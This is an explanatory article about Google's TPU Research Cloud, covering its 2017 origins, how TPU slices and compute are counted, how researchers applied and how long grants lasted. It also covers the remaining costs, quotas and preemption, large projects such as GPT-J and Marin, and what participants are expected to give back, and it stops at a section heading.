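# Google's TPU Research Cloud: how to apply, what it grants, what it asks in return and how large it is

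## What the TPU Research Cloud is and how its compute is counted

The TPU Research Cloud (TRC) is a Google programme that gives researchers free, temporary use of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for training and running neural networks. Google uses TPUs in its own products and rents them out through Google Cloud. The programme began in 2017 as the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC). Its application form was closed in a copy from May 2026, but *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a paper from November 2026, still credits the programme for computing power ("compute").

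TRC differs from two other ways of using the same chips, Google Colab and paid rental on Google Cloud. Colab, a notebook that runs code in a web browser, offers some free TPU use with no setup, and Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page (copy of 27 August 2026) presents it as a separate way to get started. Paying Google Cloud customers can rent TPUs on demand, reserve them ahead, or get a discount on TPUs that Google may reclaim with 30 seconds' warning, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* (copy of October 2026). TRC participants also use Google Cloud, each in their own project, but they get a temporary free allowance of TPUs, according to Google's *FAQ* for the programme (copy of July 2026).

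### The 2017 launch and the change of name

Stone (2017), in *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, announced the programme on 17 May 2017 as "a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs", free of charge, for research that "might not be possible otherwise". Stone argued that recent advances in medical imaging, machine translation and game playing had needed enormous amounts of computation, and that researchers with much more computing power would invent new kinds of model. In its 2017 announcement of the hardware, Google added that many top researchers had nowhere near the compute they needed. Google also reported that a translation model that had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best commercial graphics processors took an afternoon on an eighth of a TPU pod.

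Researchers could not apply on the first day, but they could ask Google to tell them when applications opened. Stone also invited people outside universities, especially those with "non-traditional backgrounds", and pointed businesses with proprietary work to a parallel trial, the Cloud TPU Alpha.

By October 2019, Stone (2019) was product manager for Cloud TPUs on the Google Brain research team and had the title of founder of TFRC. In a talk at a TensorFlow conference that month, Stone gave broader reasons for the program. Stone said that ordinary processors were gaining perhaps 3% a year on single-threaded work while the compute behind the best-known models rose steeply, and that talent was spread evenly around the world but opportunity was not. These are Google's own reasons, and it also had a commercial interest. The chips were new to outside users in 2017, and Stone's post asked participants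 for feedback that would improve the Cloud TPU platform Google was preparing to sell.

The name probably changed in the spring of 2021. *CodeTrans*, a paper from April 2021, still credits a "TensorFlow Research Cloud grant", though it may have used the old name after the change. Google had adopted the new name by 26 May 2021, the date of a notice that uses "TPU Research Cloud" on a sign-up form for new TPU software. After the change, Google told readers of its *TPU Research Cloud* page (undated copy) that everyone enrolled in TFRC was automatically in TRC. It gave no reason for the new name, but the old one no longer fit. The only machine-learning software mentioned in the 2017 offer was Google's own TensorFlow, while the later page also lists PyTorch, Julia and JAX.

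### Chips, cores, devices and pods

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a TPU does this with thousands of small multiplying circuits in a square array. The chip loads the network's parameters into the array and streams data through it. Each circuit passes its result straight to the next, so the multiplication never has to pause to access memory. A TensorCore, or core, consists of one or more of these arrays, a unit for simpler arithmetic and a unit for control. A TPU chip has one or two cores, depending on its generation.

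Google mounts several chips on a circuit board. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this board a "TPU device" and describes a v2-8 as a single v2 device with eight cores. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists four chips per board in all five training generations it reviews, from v2 in 2017 to Ironwood in 2025.

A pod is the largest group of chips that Google joins with a dedicated high-speed network, and a slice is the part of a pod that one user gets as a single machine. In 2017 Google described a pod as 64 "TPUs" giving 11.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second). Jouppi and colleagues count 256 chips in the same v2 pod. The two counts agree because Google's 2017 announcements used "TPU" to mean a board of four chips, whereas Jouppi and colleagues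 use it to mean a single chip.

The host is the ordinary computer that feeds data to the chips. Until 2021 a user's program had to reach it over the network from another rented machine; Spiridonov (2021), in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier*, announced that users could log in to the host directly. The word "host" can mean either the physical computer or a virtual machine running on it, so counts can differ. Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* lists eight hosts for a slice of 64 chips, with eight chips each. But the machine type that Google Cloud prescribes for training on that slice has only four chips, which makes sixteen virtual machines. A participant's guide of June 2026, awesomeskills.dev's *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, also gives the number as sixteen, which matters because each virtual machine needs its own network address.

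### The number after the dash

Google names a slice by its generation and a number, as in v4-32. For v2, v3 and v4, the number is a count of cores, not chips. Each chip has two cores, so a v4-32 has 16 chips, which matches the list of sizes in Google Cloud's *TPU v4*. A v3-2048 is an entire v3 pod, with 2,048 cores in 1,024 chips on 256 boards.

For v5e and v6e, the number in the name equals the number of chips, so a v5e-64 has 64 chips. (Commands use the name v5litepod, and Google Cloud gives v5litepod-8 as the way to create a slice of eight chips.) Google Cloud still defines the number as a count of cores, at least for v6e, but these chips have only one core each, so the two counts are the same. Some newer chips still have two cores. The v5p, a larger relative of the v5e, is one of them, so a v5p-128 has 64 chips.

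The table lists six slices whose names all end in 128. The peak figures per chip are for 16-bit arithmetic and come from Jouppi and colleagues for v2, v3, v4 and v5p, and from Google Cloud for v5e and v6e. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the peak per chip.

| Slice | Cores per chip | Chips in the slice | Peak per chip (teraflops) | Peak of the slice (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
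| v2-128 | 2 | 64 | 46 | 2.9 |
| v3-128 | 2 | 64 | 123 | 7.9 |
| v4-128 | 2 | 64 | 275 | 17.6 |
| v5e-128 | 1 | 128 | 197 | 25.2 |
| v5p-128 | 2 | 64 | 459 | 29.4 |
| v6e-128 | 1 | 128 | 918 | 117.5 |

The v6e slice has forty times the peak of the v2 slice with the same number in its name. Even between neighbours the name can mislead. One v5e chip is slower than one v4 chip, yet the v5e-128 comes out ahead because it has twice as many of them. Anyone comparing two grants has to convert to chips first and then multiply by the speed of the generation. (These are peaks, and real programs run below them.)

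### What "more than 1,000 Cloud TPUs" amounts to

In 2017, Stone rated each Cloud TPU at up to 180 teraflops and 64 gigabytes of fast memory, so the programme's 1,000 Cloud TPUs had up to 180 petaflops and 64 terabytes in total. Each Cloud TPU was a board of four v2 chips, with 45 teraflops and 16 gigabytes per chip, so there were 4,000 chips in all. (Jouppi and colleagues round the per-chip figure to 46 teraflops.) The whole programme was equivalent to a little under sixteen of that year's TPU pods.

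Google has kept the round number ever since, while the text around it has changed.

| Date of the page | How Google put the size | Generations named | Peak speed given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2017 | 1,000 Cloud TPUs | v2 only | 180 teraflops per device |
| Undated, after the change of name | more than 1,000 Cloud TPUs | v2 and v3 | 180 or 420 teraflops per device |
| 20 September 2024 | more than 1,000 Cloud TPU devices; thousands of chips | v2, v3 and v4 | 45, 123 or 275 teraflops per chip |
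| 27 August 2026 | more than 1,000 Cloud TPU devices; thousands of chips | none | "teraflops", with no number |

Stone's October 2019 talk falls between the first two rows. By then the number of devices was "well over 1,000", Google had recently added some v3 boards, and participants who needed more than single boards could ask for time on a pod. The undated copy is probably from before May 2022, when Google opened v4 pods to customers (Gupta and Sapozhnikov, 2022, *Google Cloud unveils world's largest publicly available ML hub*). In that post Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, called the v4 launch "a major milestone" for TRC.

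Between the undated copy and the September 2024 copy, Google also switched from giving speed per board to giving it per chip. The v2 figure fell from 180 teraflops to 45 for the same hardware, because each board has four chips. The v3 figure went from 420 teraflops per board to 123 per chip, or 492 per board. Google's rating of v3 therefore rose by about a sixth, apparently with no change in the hardware, and Google doesn't explain the increase in either copy.

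"Device" also has more than one meaning, according to the glossary. In programming it often means whatever the software treats as one processor. Gupta and Sapozhnikov wrote that a single v4 device could access 32 gigabytes of memory, against 16 on v3. A v3 chip has 32 gigabytes for its two cores, so their "device" must be one core on v3 and a whole chip on v4. Google does not define the word on the TRC page. It most likely has the older meaning there, a board, since a thousand boards of four chips each would be "thousands" of chips.

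If the programme still had exactly 4,000 chips, its total compute would depend on their generation. It would be the original 180 petaflops if all were v2, 492 if v3, 1,100 if v4 and about 3,670 if v6e. The v6e total is twenty times the 2017 figure, yet the description "more than 1,000 Cloud TPU devices" would be as true as before. With v4, the whole programme would fit inside one pod of 4,096 chips. The real pool is presumably a mixture. It includes newer chips, since the June 2026 guide covers TRC allowances of v5e-64 and v6e-64, although Google has named neither generation on any of these copies. It may well include older chips too, because a March 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* still listed v2 and v3 as available to paying customers.

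The page has also lagged behind the hardware before. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* show that customers could run v5e through Google's Kubernetes service by August 2023, but the list on the TRC page still stopped at v4 more than a year later. TRC may have had no v5e chips at the time, or nobody may have updated the page. The unchanged sentence is therefore weak evidence that the programme hasn't changed, and "more than" sets no upper limit.

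Even with a full count of chips by generation, we would not know how many are for TRC alone. In 2017 Stone described a cluster for researchers, which sounds like dedicated hardware. In the 2024 and 2026 copies, Google offers "access to a pool", which could equally be chips that paying customers also use. The v4 cluster in Oklahoma that Gupta and Sapozhnikov announced had a peak of 9 exaflops (9,000 petaflops), equivalent to roughly 33,000 chips. That is about eight times as many as the whole programme had in 2017, but Dean did not give a figure for TRC's share.

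## Applying, the free period and the costs that remain

Until at least September 2025, a researcher could ask for a share of these chips through a short web form. Google had closed that form by 30 May 2026, and by August the programme's main page no longer offered a way to apply. The length of a grant and the charges that come with it still matter to anyone who holds one.

### From the form to the first TPU

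Google's application form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, had six fields in copies from November 2024 and September 2025: first name, last name, email, organisation, job title or role, and country. Only the job title was optional. The form had no space for a research proposal or an estimate of the compute needed, although in 2017 Stone had planned to look for "the most creative and ambitious proposals" and had invited people who signed up for news of the programme to describe their computational needs.

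According to Google's FAQ (copy of 10 July 2026), the company sends invitations to approved applicants on a rolling basis, with no fixed deadlines. When an applicant accepts, Google adds free TPU quota (permission to create TPUs up to a stated limit) to the applicant's own Google Cloud project. The quota is ready to use "within minutes".

Participants could wait longer than the "minutes" Google mentions. Coma's guide, *Supercharge your AI Research with Google TPUs in VS Code*, describes joining the program for an undergraduate thesis. The guide is undated, but Coma's forum post advertising it includes a screenshot from 15 March 2025. After the first form, a welcome email arrived instantly and led to a second form. Before submitting that one, the applicant created a Google Cloud project; the account also needed active billing. Another email announced access to the TPUs within three or four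 days. Google probably counts its "minutes" from the end of that wait.

Nobody could read an application before an instant reply, so if Google was still screening applicants in 2025, it most likely did so after the second form. Google may have asked about the research on that form, but Coma doesn't list its questions.

### Who could join

Google continued to welcome people from outside universities after the 2017 launch. On its TPU price list, it invited any "researcher, student, tinkerer, artist, or entrepreneur" to apply, according to *Tpu/pricing*, a mirror of the page copied in December 2025. Coma saw no reason non-researchers shouldn't apply, as long as they were ready to share what they found.

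The programme has accepted people from well outside academic research. Google's *Researcher Spotlight* (copy of 30 July 2026), a page of participants' profiles, includes a grade 10 student in Canada who worked with a small team to adapt a six-billion-parameter language model to write code. It also profiles a web developer in Mozambique with a mathematics degree and the research team of InstaDeep, a British AI company. Google chose these profiles, so they don't show how often such applicants succeeded, and none of its pages on the programme gives an acceptance rate.

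### Whether anyone can apply now

The evidence on this conflicts. Some of it comes from lijiajie-git's *tpu-trc-quickstart*, the June 2026 participant's guide cited earlier for its count of virtual machines. The table lists the main pages by date.

| Date | Page | What it shows about admission |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | Google, programme page | An "Apply now" button |
| November 2024 and September 2025 | Google, application form | Open |
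| 30 May 2026 | Google, application form | "no longer accepting responses" |
| 11 June 2026 | lijiajie-git, user guide | Instructions for people who have just received quota |
| 10 July 2026 | Google, FAQ | Anyone can sign up on the programme page |
| 5 and 27 August 2026 | Google, programme page | No button and no mention of applying |

The form and the programme page should count for most, since people applied through them. Besides taking down a button, Google removed the mention of applying from a sentence on the page. In September 2024 that sentence said that the programme lets researchers "apply for access to" the chips, and in August 2026 it said only that the programme lets them "access" the chips.

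The FAQ is weaker evidence because it refers readers to that same programme page and is out of date in other ways. It still says participants will need to run a separate small machine to control their TPUs, which has been unnecessary since 2021.

Google was probably still admitting people in spring 2026, or had only recently stopped. In *Student researcher blocked*, a forum post copied on 30 May 2026, Rafy describes having a new grant of v5e and v6e chips while waiting on a separate application made on 8 April. Rafy gives no year, but it was probably 2026. The June guide doesn't show that Google was admitting people in June. Its date is when lijiajie-git last checked the commands and software versions, and the guide would still have been useful to someone approved shortly before the form closed.

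Searches found no announcement of the closure, replacement form or named successor. Google most likely stopped taking public applications by the end of May 2026 and kept the programme running for people already in it. It may still admit some researchers by private invitation. The August page still describes what "researchers accepted into the TRC program" will receive, though that could be another leftover. The papers that still credit TRC aren't conclusive either, since a paper can appear many months after its authors used the chips.

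Google gives out TPUs in other ways, but none directly replaces TRC. The most generous offer is its 2026 awards for machine-learning research and education with TPUs. Searches did not find Google's page for the awards, so these details come from *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*, a notice to members of a university group called MIKE Lab. The awards combined free use of the latest TPUs with a gift of $25,000 to $100,000, for university faculty and for PhD students with a faculty supervisor. Applicants had to send a one- or two-page proposal with milestones and a budget by 30 June 2026. Smaller offers have fewer conditions. Strzelczyk, in *TPU Mythbusting* (copy of May 2026), a post for Google's AI developer blog, lists a single v5e chip on Colab and eight on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, for 20 hours a month. Coma gives Kaggle's limit as 20 hours a week. Strzelczyk also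 recommends Google Cloud credits for students and researchers, but doesn't mention TRC. UBC's *Google Cloud Platform* (copy of August 2026), a page for researchers at the University of British Columbia, lists research credits of up to $5,000 for faculty, PhD students and postdocs. At the list price of $1.20 per chip-hour, $5,000 would rent 64 v5e chips for about 65 hours.

### The thirty days, and how people stayed longer

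Google doesn't state on its public pages how long a grant lasts. The quota is temporary, according to its FAQ, and in 2017 Stone promised "limited amounts of compute time". The 30-day figure comes from participants. lijiajie-git gives the period as "usually 30 days from approval", and Coma counts 30 days from the email that announces access. Under the programme's old name, a member of the fast.ai forum also described an invitation to 30 days of free use, in the thread *Tensorflow Research Cloud*. Another forum member got 90 days with a code from the TF World conference.

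The 30 days start at approval, so they include time spent setting up the project or waiting for a TPU to become available.

Coma reports that participants could ask for a 30-day extension, but doesn't say what Google wanted to know before granting one or how many it would grant. Google has published no rule on either point. People could also apply again. Stone said in 2017 that researchers were "welcome to apply multiple times with multiple projects", which is the closest Google came to an official policy on long stays. One participant wrote in *Cannot use listed and ready TPU from VM for pretraining*, a post on Google Cloud's forum, of signing up "for the third time in two years". The participant had earlier run five v3-8 devices that Google would not reclaim, but this time had barely managed to create one that it could reclaim. Now that the form is closed, people can't reapply either, unless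 Google handles returning participants privately.

Some people used TRC for years, according to profiles that Google published. InstaDeep's team joined in 2022 and soon made TRC its main infrastructure for all its research. A group at MIT had used it as its main infrastructure "over the past two years". Sayak Paul, a machine-learning engineer, joined in 2019 and was still using it in about 2022, judging by the conference papers mentioned in the profile Paul wrote.

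Two years is about 24 periods of 30 days, so these groups must have had more than a first grant and one extension. They may have renewed many times or applied again for new projects, or Google may have given them longer terms from the start. Paul's use may also have had gaps. The profiles don't include these details, but they show that 30 days was not a hard limit for participants whose work Google valued. They are a poor guide to what an ordinary applicant could expect, because Google is unlikely to have profiled someone whose extension it had refused.

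### What participants still pay for

TRC covers the TPUs, but participants pay any other Google Cloud charges. Google lists two of these in its FAQ: a small virtual machine (n1-standard-2) to drive the TPUs, and storage for training data. It calls these costs "generally minimal". In a guide, lijiajie-git gives a longer list, with charges for the host machine's processor and memory, its boot disk, outgoing network traffic and storage, and warns that leaving a machine idle overnight costs "real money".

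Google's price pages contradict the guide about the host machine and show why the FAQ is out of date. Before 2021, participants needed a separate machine, which cost extra. Google's *Cloud TPU pricing*, an archived page from the TFRC period, gives an example in which ten hours' use costs $45.00 for the TPU and $0.95 for the n1-standard-2. Spiridonov pointed out that direct access to the host could save users this expense. By March 2026, Pulumi's *gcp.tpu.Node* (2026), the documentation for a tool that sets up cloud services, marked the older arrangement as deprecated.

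The host seems to have come at no extra charge. The archived page lists a reclaimable v2 TPU without a host at $1.35 an hour, and Spiridonov gave the same figure as the lowest price for a TPU with its host. The later price list in *Tpu/pricing* has v4 chips at $3.22 an hour each and a v4 host, "which includes four TPU v4 chips and one VM", at $12.88, exactly the price of the four chips alone. These are prices for paying customers, and Google could charge TRC participants differently, but none of its pages mentions a separate fee for the host and lijiajie-git doesn't show a bill with one.

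It is unclear whether Google charges for the boot disk. According to Google's *Attach durable block storage to a TPU VM* (copy of July 2026), a TPU virtual machine "includes a 100 GiB boot disk", which could mean that the price covers the disk or only that every machine has one. If Google does bill for it, the charge would be about $10 a month for each virtual machine, based on the price of $0.10 per gigabyte a month listed for the relevant type of disk in an archived copy of Google's *persistent disk* from January 2022.

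Google does charge for storage and network traffic. Its *Cloud Storage pricing* (copy of September 2026) gives an example price of $0.020 per gigabyte a month in one US region, plus small fees for reading and writing files. Sending data out to the internet costs $0.12 per gigabyte for the first terabyte, according to nOps, a company that sells cost-tracking software. Some of that traffic may be free, because Google raised its monthly free allowance for qualifying destinations from 1 to 100 gigabytes during price changes in 2022 and 2023.

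Suppose a participant runs one v4-8, the four-chip slice in Coma's guide, continuously for 30 days. They keep 500 gigabytes of data and saved models in a storage bucket and download 200 gigabytes over the month. The number of file operations comes from Google's example.

| Item | Calculation | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Four v4 chips and their host | 720 hours at $12.88, or $9,273.60 at list price | $0 |
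| Storage | 500 GB at $0.020 | $10.00 |
| File operations | 10,000 writes or listings and 50,000 reads | $0.07 |
| Downloads | 200 GB at $0.12, with or without 100 GB free | $12.00 to $24.00 |
| Boot disk | 100 GB at $0.10, if Google bills for it | $0 to $10.00 |
| Total | | $22.07 to $44.07 |

The bill is at most half a percent of what the same TPU time would cost a customer. This figure is an estimate, because the disk price is old and storage prices vary by region. It also excludes the charge for network set-up, which Coma warns about but doesn't quantify.

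"Generally minimal" is a fair description of the costs for a project of this size, but they grow with the amount of data and possibly with the number of machines. Storing ten terabytes would cost $200 a month, and the charge continues after the free TPU period ends, until the participant deletes the files. A v5e-64 has sixteen virtual machines, so its boot disks could add $160 over a full month. Moving data between Google's locations can also cost money, which is a reason to keep the bucket near the TPU.

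A mistake with the TPUs themselves could cost far more. Each grant covers particular zones (data-centre locations), and Coma warns participants that they might have to pay if they create a TPU in the wrong one. Coma adds that Google blocks TPU sizes and types for which the project has no quota, which should prevent most accidents. A project that also has ordinary paid quota would presumably lack that protection. Google's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (copy of April 2026) lists v6e chips from $2.70 an hour each, so running 64 of them outside the grant for ten hours would cost at least $1,728.

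New Google Cloud customers get $300 in credit, which both guides suggest using for these leftover charges. The credit would easily cover the month in the table. But an account needs working billing before it can use TPUs, however small the bill. Google checks a new customer's card by placing a temporary hold of up to $1 on it. lijiajie-git found that a project with billing turned off can't use TPUs, even though it keeps its quota.

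Rafy, an undergraduate in Bangladesh, had TPU quota but couldn't start any machines without an international credit card. Rafy applied for Google's research credits to get around this, but a decision would take four to six weeks. If the TPU grant ran for the usual 30 days from approval, it could have expired before the decision on credits.

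## Quotas, preemption and large slices

A participant whose billing works and who has quota may still be unable to get a TPU. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU quotas* defines quota as a limit on the number of TPU cores that a project can use. Each TPU generation has its own limit in each zone. Google sets separate limits for on-demand TPUs, which it doesn't take back once it has assigned them, and preemptible (or "spot") TPUs, which it can take back at any time. Capacity is the number of chips free in the zone at that moment, and Google Cloud's *Manage queued resources* states that on-demand quota doesn't guarantee that enough chips will be available.

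A TRC grant is a list of such limits, and Google's approval email gives the generation, amount, zone and type of each. lijiajie-git warns that participants can't swap zones, so they can't use free v5e quota in one zone for spare chips in another.

For most TPU generations, permission by itself is easy to get. By default, Google Cloud lets a project use up to 1,536 preemptible and 512 on-demand v5e cores per zone, many times the 64 in lijiajie-git's examples. The v4 is an exception, with a default limit of zero. As of August 2025, Google Cloud required manual approval for all quota in us-central2-b, where it kept its v4 chips. TRC participants are better off than ordinary customers mainly because they don't pay.

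If the default quotas apply to a participant's project, Google might not block a v5e request in a zone outside the grant, and could bill for it. The defaults may not apply everywhere, since lijiajie-git describes zones where the limit is zero or missing and every request fails. A participant can check a zone's quota beforehand with one command.

### The v3-256 request

gzhu06, in *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, a post on Google's developer forum, described trying since Sunday to get a v3-256 slice (128 chips) in an eastern zone. Every attempt returned "no capacity", although such requests had worked well in earlier months. The post is undated, but its thread number is slightly higher than that of lukas0's *Missing `us-central2-b` when creating TPU VM*, from May 2023, so it probably dates from about then.

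The error's wording suggests that gzhu06 had the quota. According to lijiajie-git, a message about capacity means the zone is out of stock and the participant should try again or switch zones, while a message such as "Limit: 0" or "permission denied" means the request will never succeed.

A shortage is a more likely explanation than Google withdrawing large v3 slices from the zone, because Google Cloud's later list of quotas still includes v3 pod slices in us-east1-d and europe-west4-a. gzhu06 suspected a withdrawal, and a forum reply agreed, but its claim that v3 was available only in certain central US zones was probably wrong.

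Large slices are harder to get because all the chips must be free at the same time in the same pod. In *TPUv3 capacity in europe-west4*, a forum thread from September 2023, a user could not get a v3-32 for about a week but could still create a v3-8 in the same zone.

Small requests can fail too. In *Cannot create on-demand v3-8 in a queued manner*, Quasar-Kim had a TRC grant of five on-demand v3-8 devices in September 2023 but couldn't create any. In *Cloud TPU allocation time*, Avyukth had waited 12 hours for an on-demand v4-32 through TRC. The user who started *Cloud TPU Waiting times* in October 2025 had waited 24 hours for a v4-8, the smallest v4 slice that participants described, but didn't mention TRC. People tend to post when something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show how long a typical wait is.

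### What participants received

Google doesn't publish a standard grant, so the amounts in this table come from participants. The amounts are incomplete because participants who ask for help usually mention only the TPU that won't start.

| Date | Participant's account | TPUs | Zone | Type | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2022 | *Cannot use listed and ready TPU from VM for pretraining* | Five v3-8 | Not given | On-demand | 20 |
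| September 2023 | Quasar-Kim | Five v3-8 | europe-west4-a | On-demand | 20 |
| Undated, before May 2025 | Avyukth | One v4-32 | us-central2-b | On-demand | 16 |
| June 2026 | lijiajie-git (example) | One v5e-64 | Depends on the grant | Preemptible | 64 |

Grants could also mix generations and types. Google sent another participant a list, probably in 2024, with preemptible v2-8 devices in us-central1-f, preemptible v3-8 devices in europe-west4-a, and v4-8 slices of both types in us-central2-b. By June 2026, lijiajie-git's instructions covered TPUs ranging from a v2-8 to a v6e-64.

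A reply in a forum thread started by wok1909 gives a higher figure for v4, up to 50 chips for a month, in a zone "dedicated to the TRC Program". Neither detail is reliable, because Google also offered v4 chips in that zone to paying customers, and 50 isn't a multiple of four, the number of chips on a v4 board. The figure may be a rough total for several slices.

lijiajie-git's v5e-64 is a useful example for working out what a recent grant is worth. It has 64 chips with a peak of 197 teraflops each, or 12.6 petaflops in all. Running them for 30 days takes 46,080 chip-hours, which would cost $55,296 at the on-demand list price of $1.20.

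Preemptible chips are cheaper, so that figure is too high for this grant. In Google's archived price list from the TFRC period, a preemptible v2 device cost 30% of the on-demand price ($1.35 an hour against $4.50). If the same ratio held for v5e, the grant would be worth about $16,600. The next table applies the same method to two other slices, using list prices of $3.22 per chip-hour for v4 and $2.70 for v6e. (The v6e price varies by region; heise online's *KI-Chips* gives $2.97 for Amsterdam.)

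| Quota | Chips | Peak (petaflops) | 30 days at the on-demand price | Estimated value as granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4-32, on-demand | 16 | 4.4 | $37,094 | $37,094 |
| v5e-64, preemptible | 64 | 12.6 | $55,296 | $16,589 |
| v6e-64, preemptible | 64 | 58.8 | $124,416 | $37,325 |

By this estimate, the v4-32 is worth more than twice as much as the v5e-64 because Google won't preempt it, even though its peak speed is only about a third as high. The 30% ratio is dated and comes from an older chip, so today's discount could be quite different.

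These values assume that the TPUs run for all 720 hours. A participant who managed to hold the v5e-64 for a quarter of the month would have received about $4,100 worth of computing.

### From the queue to a running TPU

A participant can request a TPU directly or join a queue. A direct request fails if the zone has no capacity. Google Cloud reports a queued request's progress as a series of states.

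Once the request passes an initial check, it stays in the WAITING_FOR_RESOURCES state until enough chips are free, which lijiajie-git says takes minutes to hours. The state then changes to PROVISIONING while Google allocates the hardware. This step can take more than two hours for a large slice, and the participant can't cancel during it. When the state is ACTIVE, the TPU is ready, and the project has exclusive use of it until the participant deletes it or, if it is preemptible, Google reclaims it.

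When Google reclaims a TPU, it deletes the machines and marks the request SUSPENDED. The request doesn't rejoin the queue, so the participant has to delete it and submit a new one, with no guarantee of getting the same slice back soon.

lijiajie-git recommends queueing in every zone where the grant includes the same kind of TPU, then cancelling the other requests as soon as one succeeds. Otherwise a second slice can start unnoticed and run up charges for everything except the chips. Two requests for the same type in one zone don't help, because they draw on the same chips and the same quota.

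Participants have to manage their TPUs themselves. Google says in its FAQ that TRC quota doesn't work with Vertex AI, its managed machine learning service, or that service's predecessors, and points participants to its tutorials for ordinary virtual machines instead. Tong and Zheng (2026) report in *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* that having language models write scripts to create, inspect and restart their TPUs saved them a lot of time, since many TRC chips are preemptible.

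### Surviving preemption

Google has offered preemptible Cloud TPUs since June 2018, when Saeta (2018) announced them in *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*. According to Google Cloud's *Preemptible TPUs*, Google interrupts them when it needs the chips for something else. In lijiajie-git's experience, a preemptible slice lasts a few hours on average.

When Google takes the slice, the participant loses everything stored only on the slice's machines. To avoid having to start again, a training job can save checkpoints outside those machines. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters and the rest of the training state, from which a new machine can continue. A job that saves one every hour loses at most an hour of computation, plus the time spent getting another TPU.

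Saving at the last moment is risky because, according to lijiajie-git, Google doesn't guarantee even the 30-second warning, and a five-minute grace period applies only to maintenance. The guide recommends copying a checkpoint to a storage bucket after each stage of work.

A bucket is also the practical choice for large slices. Tong and Zheng explain that several machines can share a Google Cloud disk only if they all mount it read-only, so a training job on a slice such as a v4-256 can read its data from that disk but can't save a checkpoint there.

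### Sixteen hosts that fail together

Each of the sixteen virtual hosts in a v5e-64 runs its own copy of the training program. The copies first have to connect to one another, or each will be able to use only its own four chips. During training they repeatedly combine their results, and if one copy is missing, the others cannot finish the exchange.

If one host crashes or becomes unreachable, the whole job stops. lijiajie-git then treats the entire slice as lost and requests all 64 chips again.

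The risk rises with the number of hosts. Suppose each host independently had a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all sixteen survived the day would be 0.99 to the power of 16, or about 85%, so the slice would fail roughly once a week. (The 1% is only for illustration; neither Google nor lijiajie-git gives a failure rate.)

Careless checkpointing can cause the same kind of failure. If hosts stop to write their files and some finish sooner, those hosts may begin the next exchange before the others are ready, which halts the chips. lijiajie-git recommends software that saves in the background, with every host taking part.

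Large slices can also exceed a project's limit on external network addresses. The default is eight per region, and a v5e-64 needs 16, so the request would fail even if the participant had enough TPU quota and a slice was available. Participants can avoid the limit by giving the hosts internal addresses instead and setting up a shared gateway so that they can download software.

Google has newer tools that lessen this problem. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes a setup in which the main program runs on a separate ordinary computer, so it survives a TPU failure and can carry on with the remaining slices. This is most useful to projects with several slices, because a participant whose only slice has failed would still have to wait for a replacement.

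### GPT-J and Marin

Some projects have used far more than 64 chips. In 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained the six-billion-parameter language model GPT-J on a v3-256, the same size slice that gzhu06 later couldn't get. The model's documentation credits TRC and lists 402 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the run would have needed almost eleven days even at the slice's peak of 15.7 petaflops. Real programs run slower than the peak, so it probably took several weeks.

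Marin, an open research project led from Stanford, worked on a much larger scale in 2025. According to its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin started training on four preemptible v5p-512 slices, or 1,024 chips, and dropped to three after 18,500 steps as spare capacity became scarce. At step 21,010 it moved to a reserved v4-2048 slice, also 1,024 chips, because it could no longer rely on getting the preemptible ones. About 89% of the final model's 192,000 training steps ran on the v4 slice.

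Preemption affected the training itself as well as the schedule. With four slices, Marin processed 8,192 text sequences per step. Because 8,192 isn't divisible by three, Marin used 7,680 while it had three slices, then went back to 8,192 on the v4.

The final model was trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that would take at least seven weeks with the chips Marin had at each stage running at peak speed, not counting the runs it discarded. In practice, training seems to have taken several months. The log of the run, *Tootsie 32B*, dates from 30 April, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits one researcher with keeping the run going "all summer" while mostly working on other Marin projects.

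Marin could use preemptible chips at this scale because its software treats several slices as one large machine. According to Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, the software adds or removes slices during a run and keeps the job going if Google reclaims one. Someone with only a single v5e-64 can't do this, because there is no other slice to keep the job running.

At the list price of $3.22 per chip-hour, 30 days on a v4-2048 would cost about $2.4 million, 64 times the value of the v4-32 in the table. It is unclear how much of this came through TRC, because Marin describes its hardware without mentioning who paid for it. Customers normally buy reservations through a Google Cloud account team, and the post about Marin's software gives managing costs as the reason for relying on preemptible chips, which would be odd if all of them were free. Google may have agreed separate terms with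 Stanford, or combined TRC chips with others.

Google hasn't published rules for large TRC grants either. The closest thing is the advice in the reply to gzhu06 that participants who need many TPUs, or a particular generation, should contact TRC support with their project's timeline, objectives and requirements. This fits Stone's 2019 remark that participants could ask for time on a pod. So a large grant probably depended on a conversation with Google's staff, who would have had far more information than the application form's six fields provide.

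## What participants owe and what they have published

In return for free chips, Google asks participants to share their research, give Google feedback, follow its AI Principles, accept its Terms and Conditions, and acknowledge that it will use their information under its Privacy Policy. In its FAQ (copy of 10 July 2026), Google calls all five "program requirements" but says participants "are expected to" do them.

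On its programme page (copy of 27 August 2026), Google says it expects participants to share their work and that they "should" be willing to give feedback. Participants also "accept" the terms, "acknowledge" the privacy policy and "agree" to follow the AI Principles. On that wording, ignoring the principles breaks an agreement, whereas never publishing only falls short of an expectation.

### Sharing, feedback and credit

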